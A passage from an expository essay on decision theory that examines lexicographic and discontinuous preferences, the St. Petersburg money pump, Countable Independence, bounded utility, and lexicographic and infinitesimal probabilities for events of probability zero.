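Arrhenius and Rabinowicz recommend the safe option, which is to reject continuity for easy cases somewhere in the series. Somewhere on the way down, outcomes must change from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, and someone who is sure of a satisfactory life could reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a small gain. They acknowledge Peter Vallentyne's objection that it may be irrational to attach so much importance to a line between two outcomes that hardly differ. They answer that people care whether a life is satisfactory, as well as how it compares with other lives.

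An agent with a sharp break can satisfy all the axioms except Continuity if it compares lotteries first by their chance of falling below the line and uses everything else only to break ties. It therefore faces only limit exploitation, but in a particularly unattractive form. Suppose the line is at $20,000 a year, and the agent has a ticket that will give it $1 million a year, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of $19,999. It will swap this ticket for a sure $20,000, almost certainly giving up $980,000 a year to avoid a tiny chance of being a dollar below the line.

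It is much easier to believe that survival is infinitely more important than candy than that $20,000 is infinitely better than $19,999.

*A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) objects to Bartha and DesRoches's lexicographic theory using the example of a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. Its health advisers agree that, without a lockdown, at most x − 1 more patients will need intensive care, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open justifies this. Then the least reliable expert says the number will be x, which the government counts as catastrophic. If there is any chance that he is right, the theory implies that no economic gain can justify staying open. Yet even if hospitals have exactly x − 1 beds available, the extra patient he predicts would leave them only one bed short.

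A line between extinction and survival is less arbitrary, but small changes in probability can still determine the choice. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, started up in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but Stefánsson points out that anyone who thought there was even the slightest chance they were right, and who put avoiding extinction first, would have had to cancel the experiment, whatever its benefits.

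### A vague break

Perhaps there is a line, but it has no exact location. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this explains why continuity for easy cases is so appealing. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no single step in Temkin's series is clearly the one where continuity fails, even though it must fail somewhere.

But vagueness can make an agent exploitable. Stefánsson imagines a series of policies, each with a larger economic gain and one more patient in intensive care than the one before. If one more patient never turns a bearable outcome into a catastrophe, some gain is always large enough to justify moving to the next policy. The last policy is clearly catastrophic, so the government should prefer the first policy to it. These preferences form a cycle, and an exploiter could charge the government for going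 round it.

The government might say that some of the comparisons have no determinate answer. If it may then choose either policy, it is still permitted to go round the cycle, though it doesn't have to. If it isn't permitted to choose either one, it can't act.

The government could avoid both problems by picking a cut-off within the vague range and always using it. Stefánsson objects that the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies themselves, and that a government's earlier commitments can't make a choice impermissible. This is a reasonable objection to how the government would justify its decision, but an exploiter can use only the choices the government actually makes. A government that always applies the same cut-off makes exactly the same choices as an agent with a sharp break.

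## Infinite lotteries and events of probability zero

The proof that discontinuity alone doesn't make an agent money-pumpable covers lotteries and decision trees with finitely many branches. With infinitely many branches, an agent can satisfy Independence as stated at the start and still be led to a sure loss.

### The St. Petersburg lottery

In 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n dollars ($2, $4, $8 and so on). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows that each possible prize adds $1 to the average payoff, because a prize of 2^n dollars has probability 1/2^n. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the average is infinite.

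Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and values a lottery with finitely many outcomes at its average payout. She prefers one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. To value a ticket for the game, Lin imagines a version that stops after n flips and pays nothing if none of them was heads. This version is worth $n. The full ticket never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than $n, whatever n is.

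Lin satisfies all four axioms for finite lotteries, but her preferences about the ticket violate Continuity in the optimist form. She prefers the ticket to $1,000 and $1,000 to nothing, and she prefers any chance of the ticket, however small, to $1,000. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of the version that stops after two billion flips is worth $2,000, and the same chance of the full ticket is worth more.

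Every prize in Lin's game is an ordinary sum of money, whereas the patient in the earlier examples valued a cure above any amount of money. Russell and Isaacs show that nothing Lin could have for certain would be exactly as good as the ticket. Any finite sum is worth less. Anything worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, is also worth more than the ticket, because the ticket is sure to pay only a finite sum. Adding infinite utilities to the scale therefore doesn't provide a sure outcome equal in value to the ticket.

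### Paying to avoid a swap

Suppose Lin has a ticket, A, and an exploiter has a second ticket, B, for the same game with a different coin. The exploiter will tell Lin what A has paid and then offer her B in exchange for her prize and $100. She can pay $50 now to prevent this.

Lin knows she would accept the swap, because whatever A pays is finite, and B is worth more to her than any finite sum, even after the $100 fee. Even if A paid $1,073,741,824, she would give it up for a ticket with about a one-in-a-billion chance of paying more.

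| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A |
| Pay $50 now | A less $50 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap | B less $100 |

Before she learns anything, the two tickets look equally good, so she prefers A less $50 to B less $100 and pays the $50. However the coins land, she is $50 worse off than if she had refused both offers. This sure loss violates Gustafsson's original Principle of Unexploitability.

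Russell and Isaacs tell a similar story about a version of Lin who doesn't look ahead. Someone across town offers her B and $100 for A, and the ride there costs $50. She makes the trip, but just before trading she learns that B has paid $16. Since A is worth more to her than $116, she keeps A and goes home, having lost the $50 fare. She would have done the same whatever B had paid.

The pump seems to require Lin to be indifferent between two tickets that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. That assumption is risky here, because Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that coherent preferences rule it out for lotteries like this one. Suppose Z is the payoff of one St. Petersburg game, and we then flip another coin. One ticket pays twice Z on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays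 $2 on heads and twice Z on tails. Each offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as a ticket that pays Z, but together they always pay $2 more than two tickets that each pay Z. Someone who was indifferent between tickets with the same prizes and probabilities, and judged each swap by itself, could trade the pair for two tickets that each pay Z and lose $2 for certain.

The pump doesn't require Lin to be indifferent between the two tickets, however. If she doesn't prefer A less $50 to B less $100, then by Completeness she considers B less $100 at least as good as A less $50, so she must prefer B less $50 to A less $100. The exploiter can then use the same pump on her when she has B.

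No actual exploiter could honour the offer. Someone with $1 trillion could offer only a game with a capped prize, worth about $41. But the problem doesn't depend on money. In the post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, the ticket might be the rest of your life, if you value each year equally and your life could last any finite number of years. A genie offers to tell you how long you will live and then to let you draw again for a fee.

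### Independence with infinitely many branches

Agents that look ahead were safe in finite trees because improving what happens at a later point never makes the whole lottery worse. Lin prefers B less $100 to any prize A might pay, yet swapping every prize for B less $100 makes the whole lottery worse for Lin.

Russell and Isaacs call the principle she violates Countable Independence. Suppose we have two sequences of lotteries, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, and each Y is at least as good as the X with the same number. If we mix the Xs with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, which add up to 1, and mix the Ys with the same probabilities, the principle requires the mixture of Ys to be at least as good as the mixture of Xs. It must be better if any Y with a positive probability is better than its X.

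We can see the violation without any trades. Ticket A is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself, with the same probabilities. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so by Countable Independence A would have to be better than itself.

Countable Independence is stronger than dominance, which only compares how two options turn out in each state of the world. Lin satisfies dominance when she compares two lotteries, but she can't rely on branch-by-branch comparisons, and this leads her to carry out a dominated plan.

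Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting ordinary Independence also support the countable version. One of these reasons comes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. If a friend who shares your beliefs and preferences learns something you don't know, and can't tell you what it is but can advise you what to do, it seems that you should follow the advice. Lin already knows that a friend who knew what A had paid would always advise swapping it for B less $100, but still considers the swap bad.

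In a 2004 article, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rationality doesn't require people to choose dominant options in infinite cases. When there are infinitely many plans, each may be worse than some other, as with Gustafsson's endless series of gains. But Lin has only three plans, and neither of the others dominates keeping A. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also argued that someone who can't control their later choices isn't irrational merely because those choices combine badly. Russell and Isaacs reply that this argument would equally excuse people who violate ordinary Independence.

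Lin could also decide at the start to refuse the swap and stick to that plan. She would then have to keep a $2 prize when she would much rather pay $100 for a new ticket. Russell and Isaacs consider this "giving up", because decision theory would guide only her first decision.

### Keeping every level bounded

A common remedy is to cap utility. Suppose Lin values every dollar equally up to $1,024 and doesn't care about money beyond that. The first ten prizes each add $1 to the ticket's value, and all the larger prizes together add another $1, so the ticket is worth $11. If it pays $16, she keeps the prize, and the pump fails. She can also still prefer more money to less at every amount, as long as its utility never exceeds some limit.

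This remedy doesn't require Continuity. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends Hausner's theorem to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence if and only if we can assign each outcome a list of numbers between −1 and 1 such that the agent ranks lotteries lexicographically by their expected lists.

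The lists may be infinitely long, and even transfinite, which means that another entry can come after all the finitely numbered entries, then one after that, and so on. Mathematicians call the positions in such a list ordinals. Any two different lists still have a first entry where they differ.

If the agent also satisfies Continuity, one entry is enough, and the theorem gives an ordinary utility function with upper and lower limits. Countable Independence thus requires bounded utilities with or without Continuity. Continuity determines only whether there can be more than one entry. Russell warns that dropping Continuity alone would not solve the St. Petersburg problem.

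The pump works on the survival-first agent if both tickets leave its chance of survival unchanged, because the second entry in its pairs, which measures money, has no limit. If its utility for money had a limit, the agent would still put survival first and violate Continuity, but this pump would not work.

An agent that follows Stochastic Leximin is already safe from the St. Petersburg money pump. The expected value of each entry in its list is minus the probability of getting the corresponding sum, so it lies between −1 and 0. The agent prefers the St. Petersburg ticket to a sure $2, but prefers a sure $4 to the ticket, which has an even chance of paying only $2. So it would never give up a $4 prize for a new ticket.

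Russell and Isaacs also describe the safe preferences without numbers. They say that Y is at least twice as good as X, relative to a baseline Z, if a coin flip between Y and Z is at least as good as X. Their condition, Limitedness, rules out any infinite series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Limitedness and ordinary Independence are together equivalent to Countable Independence.

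Limitedness allows one good to be infinitely better than another, but it rules out an endless series of goods in which each is infinitely better than the last. Suppose a lottery gave some chance of every good in such a series. For any good in the series, the chance of getting the next one would outweigh having that good for certain, so the lottery would be better than every one of its prizes, whatever the probabilities. Limitedness does allow an endless series in which each good is infinitely better than the next. For example, an agent may put today's happiness above tomorrow's, tomorrow's above the next day's, and so on forever. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising, and they accept it only because it follows from Countable Independence.

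We have to apply the condition to lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose an agent compares health first and wealth second, and richer outcomes come with poorer health. The outcomes, written as (health, wealth), might include (1/2, 2), (1/4, 4) and (1/8, 8). Health never exceeds 1, so no series of outcomes keeps doubling in value. But we can mix each outcome with perfect health and little wealth, (1, 1), so that every mixture has an expected health of 1/2. The agent then ranks the mixtures by expected wealth, which grows without limit.

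These results bear on the charge that discontinuous agents are fanatical. An agent with unbounded utility is open to the same charge, and an exploiter can also lead it to a sure loss. The patient who values a cure above any amount of money is safe from this pump if their utility for money is bounded.

Vann McGee objected that bounding utility would require people to give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, if those years were far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs note that this assumes a Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever else happens. They are more troubled by an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra years of life, provided there were enough of them. His preferences seem reasonable, but an exploiter could money-pump him with a St. Petersburg ticket whose prizes are years of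 life. Russell and Isaacs say they are unsure what to conclude.

People who want to maximise expected total welfare, which has no obvious upper limit, face the same difficulty. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* argues that bounding the total would protect them from the pump but undermine the usual arguments for adding up welfare.

### A bet that can only lose

Lin's trouble comes from violating Countable Independence, and she could avoid it by having a bounded utility function that satisfies Continuity. Events of probability zero cause a different problem, even for agents with bounded utility.

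Suppose someone picks a point between 0 and 1 at random and offers you a bet that costs you $1 if the point is exactly 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. Like the earlier bet on the dart, this is a weak Dutch book. The expected loss is zero, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it, and would be even if the loss were $1 billion.

We could avoid this by giving 0.5 a tiny positive probability, but we can't do the same for every point. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have a probability of 1/100 or more, and so on. If we list these groups one after another, the list eventually includes every point with a positive probability. But a line has too many points to list, so most of them must have a probability of zero.

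The bettor isn't exploited in Gustafsson's sense, because the loss isn't certain. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* distinguishes two tests. The first, due to Bruno de Finetti, requires only that no set of acceptable trades lose at least some fixed amount in every state of the world. Someone who accepts the bet on 0.5 passes it. The second, stricter test also forbids trades that lose in some state and gain in none, so anyone who treats a possible event as impossible fails it.

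To pass the stricter test for every point, an agent has to violate Continuity. Such an agent prefers $1 to nothing and nothing to the bet on 0.5. Under Continuity, some chance of winning $1 would be too small to make up for the risk of the bet. The agent would then in effect be giving 0.5 a positive real probability, and we have just seen that it can't do this for every point. For most points, then, any chance of the dollar must outweigh the risk, which is the optimist form of discontinuity. This form seems much less fanatical than the patient's, because the agent risks only a loss that has no real chance of happening.

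### Lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities

In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed a theory in which an agent has a list of probability distributions instead of one. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option under every distribution on the list, then compares the results lexicographically. Unlike in Hausner's theorem, utilities are ordinary numbers, so any discontinuity comes from the agent's beliefs.

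For the random point, let the first distribution spread the probability evenly over the line, and let the second put all of it on 0.5. The agent uses the second distribution only to break ties. The bet has the expected values (0, −1) and refusing it has (0, 0), so the agent refuses. But it wouldn't pay even a cent to avoid the bet, because paying would have the values (−0.01, −0.01).

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel considered only finitely many states. Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (2018) gives an example with enough distributions to cover the whole line. We put all the points in a transfinite order, start with the uniform distribution, and then add one distribution for each point that puts all the probability there. An agent with this list refuses every bet that can lose and can't win. If the losing points cover some length of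 the line, the bet's expected value under the first distribution is negative. If they don't, that expected value is zero, and the next nonzero one is negative because it belongs to a losing point.

However, the order of the points is arbitrary, and it greatly affects the agent's preferences. The agent would rather win $1 if an earlier point is drawn than $1 million if a later one is drawn, even though nothing about the two points makes one more likely.

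Another approach uses infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, an event might have a probability of 1/2 + 3ε. We can combine a list of two distributions into one by giving the first a weight of 1 − ε and the second a weight of ε. Halpern proves that lists and infinitesimals can represent the same preferences when there are finitely many states, but that infinitesimals are more general when there are infinitely many.

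One of his examples is a natural number picked at random, with every number equally likely. We can give each number an infinitesimal probability ε and a set of k numbers a probability of kε. No list of distributions can do this. The first distribution on the list to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number that same probability, and the probabilities of enough numbers would then add up to more than 1.

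Hammond's reason for using infinitesimals comes from game theory. To check whether players' strategies are in equilibrium, we ask how the others would respond if one player did something unexpected. But in equilibrium that move has probability zero, and we can't condition on an event of probability zero in the usual way. Hammond therefore gives every branch of a decision tree a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal.

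Hammond needs to multiply these probabilities along the branches, and lists don't contain enough information for this. If two independent events each have a probability of ε, the chance of both should be ε². Halpern gives an example in which the agent would make the same choices if that chance were ε³, so we can't tell from the corresponding list whether the events are independent. Hammond instead uses ratios of polynomials in ε, which we can add, multiply and divide like ordinary numbers. He lets infinitesimal differences matter only when the ordinary probabilities leave a tie, and he requires continuity only when all the probabilities are real. The agent then maximises the expected value of an ordinary utility function, and that expected value may include infinitesimals.

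*Formal Power Series Representations* covers infinitely many states. It uses sums such as a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε², which can have infinitely many terms, and compares two sums by the first term that differs. Any coherent set of preferences, including one that passes the stricter test, extends to a complete ranking of all bets, and expected values of this kind represent that ranking. In particular, if we start by ranking all the points on a line as equally likely, we can give every point the same positive probability. The agent can then refuse the bet on any point without having to put the points in an arbitrary order.

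### Difficulties with limits

Infinitesimals make it harder to say what an infinite series of probabilities adds up to. The running totals of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. With real numbers, the sum is 1, the smallest number that none of the totals exceeds. But if ε is a positive infinitesimal, 1 − ε is also above every total, and so is the smaller number 1 − 2ε. Halpern points out that there is no smallest such number, so he defines limits separately for the real part and each power of ε, which makes the sum 1 again.

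With this definition, an agent's preference can reverse in the limit. In one of Halpern's examples, the first state has a probability of 1/3 − ε, the second has 1/3 + ε, and the rest have 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. The agent would rather bet on the first state than on the third to the millionth, because the total probability of any finite number of those later states is below 1/3 by a positive real amount. But all the later states have a total probability of exactly 1/3, so the agent would rather bet on all of them than on the first state. Lists of distributions can produce the same reversal.

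Equal infinitesimal probabilities can expose an agent to another sure loss. The expected values in *Formal Power Series Representations* are only finitely additive, so the value of an infinite combination of bets need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The probability that the random natural number is among the first n numbers is nε. This is infinitesimal for every n, even though the number is certain to be among the first n for some n.

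Suppose two natural numbers are picked independently in this way. Ticket A pays $100 if the first number is larger, and ticket B pays $100 if the second is larger. They look equally good, and each is worth about $50. The agent holds A. An exploiter will reveal the first number and then offer B in exchange for A and $20, unless the agent pays $10 now to prevent this.

Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the second number is almost certain to be larger. The agent would then value B at almost $100 and A at almost nothing, so it would pay $20 to swap A for B. It foresees that if it refuses to pay now, it will end up with B minus $20, which it currently values at about $30. It therefore pays $10 to keep A, for a total value of about $40, though it could have kept A for free by refusing both offers. This is the St. Petersburg pump again, but with a prize of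 only $100, so bounding the agent's utility doesn't prevent it.

Halpern's list of distributions for the random point avoids this problem if utilities are bounded. Each distribution is countably additive, so an agent that improves its position on every branch improves the whole lottery. The agent can therefore satisfy Countable Independence and refuse every bet that can only lose, but only by treating some points as infinitely more likely than others for no reason.
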